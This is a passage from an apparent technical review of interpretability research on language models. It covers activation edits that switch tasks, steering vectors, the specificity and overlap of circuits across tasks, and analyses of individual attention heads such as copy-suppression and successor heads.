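In a separate experiment, the researchers altered a fact instead of a head. They took the difference between the activations for an arrow being present and being absent, and added it across that arrow's statement before layer 12, leaving the written prompt unchanged. They did this under both questions. In Gemma, the effect on the answer was 13 to 17 logits larger when the question depended on that arrow than when it didn't. In Qwen, it was 36 to 52 logits larger.

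Much of this gap arises late in the prompt. For the arrow A → B in Gemma, restoring the original values of the later activations between the end of the question and the last token cut the gap from 13.1 to 6.4 logits. In Qwen, the same reset removed nearly all of it. An experimenter who tested a factual edit under only one question could therefore badly misjudge its strength.

### Switching the question inside the model

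Mohapatra and Bassett then changed the task without changing the prompt. For this they used two simpler questions, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2, which differ by a single digit. The facts come first and the question last. The edit is an average difference in activations:

$$\Delta_{\text{task}} = \big\langle H_{\text{Fact 2}} - H_{\text{Fact 1}} \big\rangle$$

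$H$ holds the residual stream just before layer 12, from the digit to the end of the prompt. The averages come from graphs where both questions have the same answer, so the vector can't simply encode "True" or "False". Adding it to a prompt that asks about Fact 1 should make the model answer about Fact 2, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

In both Gemma and Qwen, the edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers. It also kept the right answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions have the same answer, so it does not simply reverse every answer. Two random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers. The average lead for the answer to the written question went from +8.99 to −8.97 logits in Gemma and from +24.10 to −24.13 in Qwen.

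These perfect scores are less surprising given where the edit acts. A token can affect only its own position and later ones, so the edit covers every position at which the two prompts can differ. If it used the exact difference for each prompt, every later layer would receive the same input as in a run with the other digit, and the switch would be guaranteed. The experiment shows that one average vector, made from prompts with other node names and not adjusted to the graph, is close enough to the exact difference to produce the same switch.

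The late heads then responded to the other fact. To measure this, the researchers changed one fact at a time and recorded the mean squared change in a head's output. The table shows these responses before and after the edit. The written question was always about Fact 1.

| Head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 (26.9) | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma H3 (32.7) | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
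| Qwen H2 (24.17) | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen H3 (32.13) | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

Heads outside the selected set shifted too. The researchers scored every head in both models from −1 to 1, where 1 means the head's response moved entirely from the original fact to the other one. In roughly the last third of the layers after the edit, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. The pattern of influence among the four sites, measured along directions for the two facts, also moved closer to the pattern for the other question. The squared distance between the two patterns fell by 93 per cent in Gemma and 77 per cent in Qwen.

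This is a larger change in role than the reversal of Gemma's heads between a false sentence and a false paragraph. The heads may still be performing one function in two settings, because changing the fact the question asks about also changes the right answer, and a head that only tracks the answer would show the same pattern.

### Why the edit works at its natural size

The idea of moving a task between prompts goes back to Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They gave models a few examples of a rule, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", and copied the residual stream from a middle layer at the last arrow. When they put this vector into a prompt with examples of another task, the model followed the injected task 77 to 95 per cent of the time, across three pairs of tasks.

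A vector can also change the task without resembling anything the model computes on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors, which average the outputs of selected heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They added one to prompts whose examples had mismatched answers, such as "dog → gato", to see whether it would restore the task. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activations with those from a correct prompt, from one layer onward. This replacement gave the right answer on all 64 prompts in each model.

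The function vector achieved 54 per cent of that gain in a Qwen model and 82 per cent in a Llama model, but it had to be 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference between the correct and mismatched prompts at that point. When it was scaled down to the size of that difference, it did almost nothing. Copying the correct activation at only one layer also gave less than 2 per cent of the gain.

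Mohapatra and Bassett's vector needed no scaling, probably because it leaves no information about the original question for later layers to use. In Shih and colleagues' experiment, the last token could still attend to the mismatched examples after the edit. Their edits were also at layers 7 and 8, perhaps before much information about the task had reached the last token. This might explain why Hendel and colleagues had more success with a single layer.

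Shih and colleagues argue that an edit changes a model's internal state only if later computation uses the new value as it would use one the model had computed itself. They demonstrated this with models trained to write down a running state as they followed a list of moves. When they edited the hidden value behind one written token, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 or 91 per cent of the time, depending on the rules. The graph edit passes a similar test, because the same vector leads to "True" on some graphs and "False" on others, depending on which fact it selects.

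It is less clear how widely such a vector would work. The two graph questions differ only in the digit, but the same task can also be given as a set of examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that instructions and examples activate only partly overlapping mechanisms, so a vector built from one may fail on prompts that use the other.

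### Restoring one late head

H2 and H3 may now be responding to the wrong fact, so Mohapatra and Bassett tested whether repairing one of them is enough. They left the early edit in place and restored a single head's output to what it was before the edit, correcting for the effect of random changes to the same head.

| Head restored | Gain for the original answer, in logits | Share of the switch undone |
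|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| Gemma H3 | 0.29 | 1.6% |
| Qwen H2 | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Qwen H3 | 0.66 | 1.4% |

Nearly every late head responds to the new fact, so when one is restored, the others still produce the answer. In the colour task in GPT-2 medium, by contrast, redirecting three inhibition heads repaired most of the errors. A head whose response changes greatly with the task is evidently not always a good place to intervene. The researchers did not restore larger groups of heads, so it is unknown how many would be needed.

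In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied heads in Llama-70B that attend to whichever item in a list fits the question, such as the only fruit. They copied the heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into one with a different list, asking for a vehicle. Here too, changing one head often had too little effect, because other heads counteracted the change. Changing 79 together, less than 2 per cent of the model's heads, made the model choose the fruit in the new list 86 per cent of the time.

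That result depends on the order of the prompt. When the question came before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect. The model could then mark each item as a match while reading it, and the last token only had to look up the mark. Mohapatra and Bassett's prompts all give the facts before the question, so their late heads might play a smaller part if the order were reversed.

Evidence that a head matters can also mislead about what its output carries. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports that removing a group of five heads from a Qwen model damaged its clock-time calculations. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing that head, and a simple classifier could read information about the task from the group. But copying the leading head's output from an addition prompt into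 a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while copying it from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The copied output therefore carried something about the context, but not the instruction to add.

Quirke tested single heads and groups of up to five in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found no clean transfer. He tested only about half of the planned combinations of model and task, and leaves open the possibility that a transferable instruction exists. Sharma and colleagues copied queries rather than outputs, changed far more heads and used a much larger model, and any of these differences could explain their success.

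### Predicting a head's effect in the current task

If a head's influence depends on the task, a prediction of what happens after an intervention should take the task into account. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this with a response map, a matrix that converts a change in H2's output into a predicted change in H3's. They nudge H2 up and down along two directions, one for each fact, and record the resulting differences at H2, written $a_k$, and at H3, written $b_k$:

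$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{b_k\,a_k^{\top}}{\lVert a_k\rVert^2}$$

Each term measures how much of a new change lies along $a_k$ and predicts a proportional amount of $b_k$. For every prompt, the researchers fitted one map without the task edit and another with it. They then replaced H2's output with its value from a run in which one fact had changed, and compared H3's response with two predictions, one from the map for the current task state and one from the average of the two maps.

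The map for the current state reduced the mean squared error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen. The difference is easier to interpret if we compare both with a prediction that H3 won't change.

| Prediction | Error in Gemma | Error in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No change at H3 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the two maps | 39.5% | 84.8% |
| Map for the current task state | 18.3% | 80.6% |

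In Gemma, a map that ignores the task state is already useful, and the right map is much better. In Qwen, even the right map leaves four-fifths of the error, so the small improvement doesn't show that the task matters less there. The map may be too crude to reveal the task's effect. It contains only two directions and, if these are at right angles, the factor of one half makes it underestimate the response to each.

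The map is also linear. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) tested similar linear predictions in GPT-2-style models, using the gradient of the output with respect to the residual stream. The predictions held for small interventions within a limited range. Fully replacing H2's output may fall outside such a range.

A more serious limit on practical use is that each map comes from the prompt it is tested on. The researchers had to nudge H2 on that prompt, record H3's response, and measure how the changed fact altered H2. Someone planning an intervention would want a map fitted to one prompt to predict what happens on the next, and this experiment doesn't show that it will.

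The rest of the prompt can alter a head's effect even when the instruction stays the same. The researchers asked versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on graph tasks whether two arrows were both present. One arrow was absent, and they added to H2 the change that would normally accompany its appearance. This should change the answer only if the other arrow is present. The mean squared response at H3 to the same change was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen when the other arrow was present as when it was absent. But after the researchers corrected for altered versions of the change, Gemma showed the expected effect for only one of the two arrows and a small opposite effect for the other.

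All these measurements cover only the first token of a one-word answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the heads that copy from the context vary from one generated token to the next, and that removing the ones active at a given step severely reduces performance. In longer outputs, a head chosen for its effect on the first token may therefore have little effect a few words later.

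## Removing one task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks

Most of the interventions so far were tested on the task they were designed for and perhaps one or two others. An edit to a model's weights applies to everything it does, so it matters whether the components used for one task are also used for others. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks, removed each in turn, and measured accuracy on all six.

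The tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The models are Qwen3 4B and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

### Consistency and specificity

Patching every component separately on thousands of prompts would take too long, so Li and Subramani estimated the effects with two faster methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) compares a prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. It multiplies the change in a component's output by a gradient, the rate at which the right answer's score changes with that output. The gradient is averaged over several points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) also multiplies the change in output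 by a gradient, but computes the gradient with modified rules.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores form that example's circuit. The task's circuit contains every component that appears in at least half of the example circuits.

Consistency is the extent to which the same components recur across examples. Li and Subramani measure it as reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

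$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Here $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 24 components and 18 of them are in $S$, that example contributes 75 per cent.

To measure specificity, they set every component in a circuit to zero. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the resulting fall in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, when the circuit belongs to task B. The specificity gap for task A compares the damage from its own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

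$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

The accuracies below are invented. They show two models' scores on addition.

| Circuit removed | Model with a specific addition circuit | Model without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Addition | 20% | 20% |
| Logical expressions | 60% | 22% |
| IOI | 75% | 18% |
| Colour questions | 80% | 25% |
| ARC Easy | 85% | 21% |
| ARC Challenge | 90% | 24% |

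Removing the addition circuit lowers both models' scores by 78 points. In the left-hand model, removing the other circuits lowers the score by 38, 23, 18, 13 and 8 points. The average is 20, which is 58 points less than for the addition circuit. In the right-hand model, the average for the other circuits is 76 points, a difference of only 2.

### Stable components and specific neurons

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks as the units, leaving attention heads out.

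| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific to their tasks. For example, removing the circuit for science questions harms addition about as much as removing the addition circuit does. Nearly all of the RelP gap comes from the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it ranges from −1.0 to 1.1 points.

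Neuron circuits show the opposite pattern. With EAP-IG, an example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24,000 neurons, but on average only about 2,200 recur in at least half of a task's examples. Removing this recurring set still does serious damage, mostly to the task it came from.

The contrast remained when Li and Subramani set outputs to average values instead of zero. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

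They also tested sparse features in Gemma 2 2B, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe the residual stream as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. The features behaved much like neurons in both consistency and specificity. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, compared with at least 91 per cent on every task for components (heads and MLP blocks). As a percentage of each task's original accuracy, the average specificity gap was 28.3 for features, 29.7 for neurons and −0.2 for components. The feature circuits had the advantage of being smaller, averaging 226 features, about a tenth of the number of neurons in the neuron circuits.

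IOI is an exception to the pattern for neurons and features. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, and so did removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples in Gemma. But removing each example's own highest-scoring features cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to the next. Keeping only the recurring features for IOI therefore discards the ones that matter most for the answer.

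### What all six tasks share

When two tasks' circuits overlap, the components found in only one circuit might still be specific to its task. To test this, Li and Subramani identified the components that appeared in the circuit for every example of a task, then compared the tasks in pairs. For each pair, they separately removed the components common to both tasks and those exclusive to each.

Removing the common components did the most damage on every task except addition. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself, so they would be poor targets for a narrow edit. Removing the components exclusive to addition, by contrast, eliminated 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. Addition evidently has some mechanisms of its own, but losing a quarter of the accuracy elsewhere would still be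 a serious side effect.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits under EAP-IG. Fourteen were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, and Li and Subramani examined where these attended from the end of the prompt:

- Head 4.10 gives 76 per cent of its attention to the marker that begins the text and only 10 per cent to the body of the prompt. Researchers call this an attention sink.
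- Head 9.21 divides its attention about equally between that marker and the body. On the three multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.
- Head 15.18 gives 74 per cent of its attention to the body, largely to whichever words matter for the task. It puts 34 per cent on the digits in addition, and 47 per cent on the names in IOI.

Head 15.18 fits the idea of general-purpose machinery well. Its attention moves from digits to names as the prompt changes, but it may be fetching important words in both cases. Li and Subramani did not test what the 14 MLP blocks contribute, but they suggest that the blocks store knowledge or put tokens into a form that later layers can use, which nearly any task would need.

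### Large units and large removals

Another explanation is superposition, where two tasks may rely on different features that share space in the same component, so removing the component destroys both. Overlap can also arise without superposition because an MLP block is large. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely separate neurons in the same block.

The neuron results suggest that unit size explains part of the overlap. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. For neuron circuits, it was at most 0.19 in any model, except between the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. Tasks that share most of their MLP blocks therefore seem to depend on largely different neurons within them. Superposition is still possible, since a neuron can take part in several features, and the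 comparison does not measure overlap inside attention heads.

The amount removed also differs greatly between the two kinds of circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks. Removing it leaves only attention heads, so almost any task would probably fail, as IOI did in GPT-2 small without its later MLP blocks. If removing each of the six circuits takes out most of the MLP blocks, accuracy will fall close to its minimum in every case, so the specificity gap cannot be large. The neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, contain about 1 per cent of the neurons.

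Results at other circuit sizes fit this explanation. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. When they used the top 30 per cent of neurons for each example, the average gap for neuron circuits fell to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP. So part of the difference between components and neurons is probably due to how much of the model each removal takes away.

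The same problem affects their check that a circuit matters at all. They compare removing each circuit with removing a random set of components from outside it that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks. The addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains every MLP block, so no random set can match it exactly. The extra damage from removing the circuit may show only that MLP blocks matter more than heads.

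Changing the scoring method altered the list of components more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The EAP-IG figure is high partly because MLP blocks made up between 93 and 99 per cent of the circuits in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and each example's circuit has room for 24 components, so these circuits could hardly differ. The EAP-IG circuits for IOI and logical expressions were identical in the Gemma models.

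This disagreement weakens any claim that a particular list of components is the circuit for a task. It matters less for the finding of low specificity, which holds for both methods. But both sets of results come from models with at most four billion parameters and tasks with short answers, and larger models may have enough capacity for circuits to overlap less.

### Less overlap between connections

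Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found much less overlap. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, with five about its use, including IOI, Colored Objects and Greater-Than. They studied five models with two to eight billion parameters. Each circuit is the smallest set of top-scoring edges that recovers at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

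The median overlap between tasks was 0.11. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had the highest overlap, at 0.43. The overlap among IOI, Colored Objects and a task about which object is in which box averaged 0.27. Merullo and colleagues counted heads instead of edges to get their figure of 78 per cent for IOI and Colored Objects.

Yet every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's MLP blocks. The edges shared by every task ran almost entirely between these blocks, forming what they call an "MLP backbone" through the full depth of the model. Excluding this backbone at least halved the size of the circuits but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

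Comparing edges explains part of the difference from Li and Subramani's results, because two tasks can use the same component but send it information by different routes. The IOI variants with extra repeated names were a small example, since GPT-2 small used the same heads with additional connections. But Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits of whole components, and most pairs of tasks still overlapped little. Both studies used EAP-IG, and Li and Subramani's overlap remained above 0.5 when they enlarged their circuits to the top 30 per cent. The remaining difference may come from the choice of tasks or how each study turned scores into circuits, but neither study isolates the cause.

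Hanna and colleagues also ran one task's circuit on another task and measured its faithfulness, where 1 again means matching the full model. They gave everything outside the circuit its values from altered prompts instead of setting it to zero.

| Circuit and test task | Median faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Both about the form of language | 0.11 |
| Both about its use | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

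One task's circuit can rarely perform another task, even though both circuits contain every MLP block. This is compatible with the widespread damage that Li and Subramani observed, because removing a component can break many tasks even if that component isn't enough to perform any of them.

Counting every shared component equally can also hide differences in importance. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) searched Gemma-9B for small groups of heads that support judging grammar, checking sums and checking arithmetic word problems. Grammar and sums shared many heads with weak effects, while sums and word problems shared more heads with strong effects. The most important heads for each task were mostly separate, which is encouraging for targeted edits. However, the test was lenient. A group of heads had to restore only a quarter of the lost performance, and performance was measured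 by applying a separate classifier to the model's final activations instead of checking its answers.

### Overlap that reflects a common operation

If shared components carry out a common operation, the circuits for tasks that need similar operations should overlap more, and combining them might produce a new ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested this in a small model that they trained to edit strings. The edits include copying a string, repeating it, reversing it, and "echo", which copies the string and adds its last symbol again. The researchers searched for circuits among the individual outputs of the attention and MLP modules, and the circuits they found contained between 13 and 39 per cent of these outputs.

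Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, but the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42. Each of these three kept about 16 per cent of the outputs, and two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.09.

But greater overlap between two circuits did not mean that one could perform the other's task. The swap circuit reversed only 27 per cent of strings correctly, and the reverse circuit swapped only 1 per cent, despite their overlap of 0.42. The repeat circuit copied 90 per cent of strings correctly, although its overlap with the copy circuit was only 0.27. This makes sense because repeating a string includes copying it once.

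Mondorf and colleagues then combined the repeat and reverse circuits by keeping every unit that belonged to either.

| Circuit | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat alone | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse alone | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both combined | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The combined circuit could echo most strings, which neither circuit could do alone. But it lost almost all ability to reverse them, even though it contained the whole reverse circuit. This may be partly because the units outside the combined circuit were fixed at their average values for the repeat task. The model has just 58 million parameters and learned only these operations, so it is unclear whether circuits in a general language model would combine this way.

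Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, compared English and Chinese versions of IOI in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. How often each head made a large contribution correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task. Most of the important heads also had the same role in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the other name. The two versions of IOI therefore share more than a set of heads that every prompt uses, although the correlation of 0.48 suggests that such heads exist too.

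The past-tense task provides a contrast. English marks the past on the verb, as in "visited", while the task's equivalent Chinese sentences used the same form for past and present. Zhang and colleagues removed the last few MLP blocks of Qwen2-0.5B and counted how many of 62 verbs the model still ranked first. The number fell from 36 to 11 in English but only from 16 to 15 in Chinese.

Removing these whole MLP blocks affected one language much more than the other. MLP blocks are therefore not always general-purpose, and an intervention can be fairly specific without targeting individual neurons. However, the Chinese score was low to begin with, and the experiment covered only this task.

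### Steering one task with a direction from another

Steering can test more directly whether shared heads do the same job. If they do, a direction learned from one task should have a similar effect on another. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tried this with three tasks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. It moves to Juniper Lane, either after she has left or while she watches. The model must say where she would look for it.
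- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck before or after the move, and the model must say where the photograph shows it.
- **Code.** A Python program makes either a separate copy of a list or a second name for the same list, and then changes an item. The model must give that item's value in the copy or under the second name.

All three tasks require the model to tell whether a belief, photograph or copy still matches the current state of things. Sahin and colleagues call a mismatch "divergence". To find the heads that track it, they copied each head's output from prompts with a mismatch to prompts without one, and vice versa. Across the model's 1,920 heads, the effects of this copying were similar for all three tasks, with correlations between tasks of 0.76 to 0.90 when negative effects were counted as zero.

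They then chose 22 heads that were important for divergence in the belief task, all in layers 28 to 36. For each head and task, they subtracted the average output on prompts with a mismatch from the average output on prompts without one. The result is a vector $d$. To steer one task with a direction from another, they changed the head's output $z$ to

$$z' = z + s\,\lVert d_{\text{target}}\rVert\,\frac{d_{\text{source}}}{\lVert d_{\text{source}}\rVert}$$

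The edit takes its direction from the source task and its size from the target task. The sign $s$ is +1 for a prompt with a mismatch and −1 for one without, so the edit always pushes towards the opposite state. This should raise the score of the wrong answer relative to the right one.

On belief prompts, the belief direction moved this difference by 20.9 logits more than a random direction of the same size. The photograph direction moved it by 23.2, and the code direction by 15.6. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

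| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A direction taken from Python code that mentions no people can shift the model's prediction of where Alice will look. Shuffling the directions among the 22 heads brought the effects to within one logit of zero, so each head needs its own direction. The transfer between tasks is better evidence for a shared function than a list of common components, because heads that stored the tasks in separate directions would not respond to a direction taken from another task. The transfer is incomplete, though, especially from code to photographs. The heads may also carry information specific to each task, or later components may use their output differently.

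A large shift in logits does not always change the model's answer. In a separate experiment on belief prompts, Sahin and colleagues steered the residual stream after layer 41, using the average difference between false and true beliefs. Subtracting this direction from false-belief prompts moved the logits by 13.5 towards the wrong location, but the model chose that location only 5.3 per cent of the time. Adding it to true-belief prompts moved the logits by 5.4, yet the model chose the wrong location 31.1 per cent of the time.

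Adding the direction also affected the model's answers to questions unrelated to beliefs. On 225 simple questions about locations, the average probability of the right answer fell from 0.90 to 0.63. On 225 other prompts about facts, arithmetic, language and code, the model's most likely next token stayed the same 98.7 per cent of the time. A test on general prompts alone would have missed most of the damage, which occurred on questions similar to the ones the direction was meant to change.

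## Describing everything one head does

A head that matters for six tasks may do six different jobs, or one job used in all six. Head 15.18 in Llama 3.2 3B, which attends to digits in addition problems and to names in IOI prompts, could be doing either. Testing more tasks one at a time doesn't settle this, because each task shows how the head behaves on only one kind of prompt. The alternative is to describe what the head does across ordinary text, then measure how much of its effect the description covers.

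### A head that lowers the scores of repeated words

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tried this on head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. They conclude that its main job is copy suppression, which works as follows on the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, and "love" is already in the text.
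2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's attention therefore depends on what the model is about to output. The researchers checked this in the weights by giving the head an idealised query, containing only the prediction of a single token, and comparing it with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the best match was the predicted token. The match was much weaker when the query contained the token as an input instead of as a prediction. This suggests that the head was not just matching similar vectors, which was a possibility because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

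They then calculated what the head would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose scores fell most. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed 78 per cent of the time.

### How much of the head's effect this explains

McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, to test whether copy suppression is what makes the head useful. They sampled from the 5 per cent of next-word predictions that the head improved most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80 per cent of the sampled cases, three conditions held: a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely next words just before the head acted, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention, and the word was among the ten whose scores the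 head lowered most.

A stricter test deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. For each word the head attends to, the researchers kept only the part of the output that lowers that word's own score. They did this only for the 5 per cent of earlier words that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest of the output with averages. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

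$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{all but copy suppression removed}}}{D_{\text{whole head removed}}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9 per cent of the effect of the head's direct output on predictions, and 88.1 per cent on the 1 per cent of predictions where the head mattered most. If replacing the whole direct output with averages changed the predictions by 0.0100 and the selective version changed them by 0.0023 (both figures are invented), copy suppression would explain 77 per cent of the effect.

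Most of the unexplained part concerns what the head writes. Restricting only which words it could read from preserved 95.2 per cent of the effect, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1 per cent. The head may also lower the scores of related words, which this test would count as unexplained. The test keeps the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head will suppress a given word. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot predict this precisely.

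### The negative mover in IOI

Copy suppression explains more simply why head 10.7 lowers the score of the right answer in IOI. At the end of the sentence, the name movers in layer 9 raise the score of "Mary", a word already in the text. Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its score, though not by enough to change the answer. This behavior isn't specific to names, and it affects the right answer in this task because that answer is a copied word.

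The same description covers anti-induction, which was named as a separate role but is the same function on different prompts. In anti-induction, some heads lower the score of the token that the induction heads predict on repeated sequences of random tokens. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked first on both this measure and the equivalent one for IOI.

McDougall and colleagues found some support for Wang and colleagues' guess that negative heads hedge the model's predictions. They measured each head's direct effect on the model's overconfidence and found that head 10.7 reduces it, while most other heads increase it. But they also write that removing head 10.7's effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, which would suggest that the head increases confidence.

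Copy suppression may not explain every negative head. In GPT-2 medium, McDougall and colleagues found the same attention pattern most clearly in two heads, both among the three most negative on IOI. But head 19.1 in that model, which Merullo and colleagues studied, attends to "John" after earlier movers have raised the score for "Mary". On the colour task, it mostly ignores the colours, even though the movers have raised their scores too. Simple copy suppression would predict that the head attends to "Mary" and to the colours.

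### Heads with several functions

Some heads are hard to cover with a single description. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They tested heads on eight kinds of sequence, including digits, months and letters, and called a head a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it raised the logit of the next item more than that of any other item in the same sequence. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

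Much of the counting in eight kinds of sequence relies on a shared representation, though it could look like eight functions. In head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4b, the researchers found input features that track the last digit of an item's position, so "2", "32" and "February" share one. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head output "eighth". When the change raised the last digit, this edit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months, but it failed on days and letters.

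The same head also does other things on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues took 128 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and identified the predictions that the head improved. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the improvement. About a third came from completing acronyms, copying earlier words, or skipping ahead in a sequence, such as predicting "third" after "first". The remaining 28.7 per cent fitted none of these categories.

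Predicting a later item may be a side effect of succession, because the head's weights favour higher items over lower ones in general. Acronyms are harder to explain that way, because no counting is involved when the head helps to produce "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (".

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They decomposed each attention layer's output into sparse features and assigned features to heads by how much of each feature's direction came from each head. They then inspected each head's top ten features. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two jobs.

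The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. In a check that did not use the features, removing this head damaged both tasks more than removing any of the other 11 heads in layer 10.

The 90 per cent figure depends on how broadly one defines a job. Someone who sees separate features for suppressing "love" and "Adobe" might miss the rule that connects them, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they could have overlooked such general functions. A head can also seem to change roles because its one function depends on a condition. Head 5.1 of GPT-2 small continues repeated patterns mainly when at least two preceding tokens match. When the researchers changed real examples so that only one token matched, the head's average attention to the token induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05. For head 5.5, which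 needs only one match, average attention to that token remained at 0.43.

### Two heads that look alike on a narrow test

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of each possibility in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Earlier work had linked one head to measuring the width of a line of text. In ordinary text, this head also connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that these are distinct functions.

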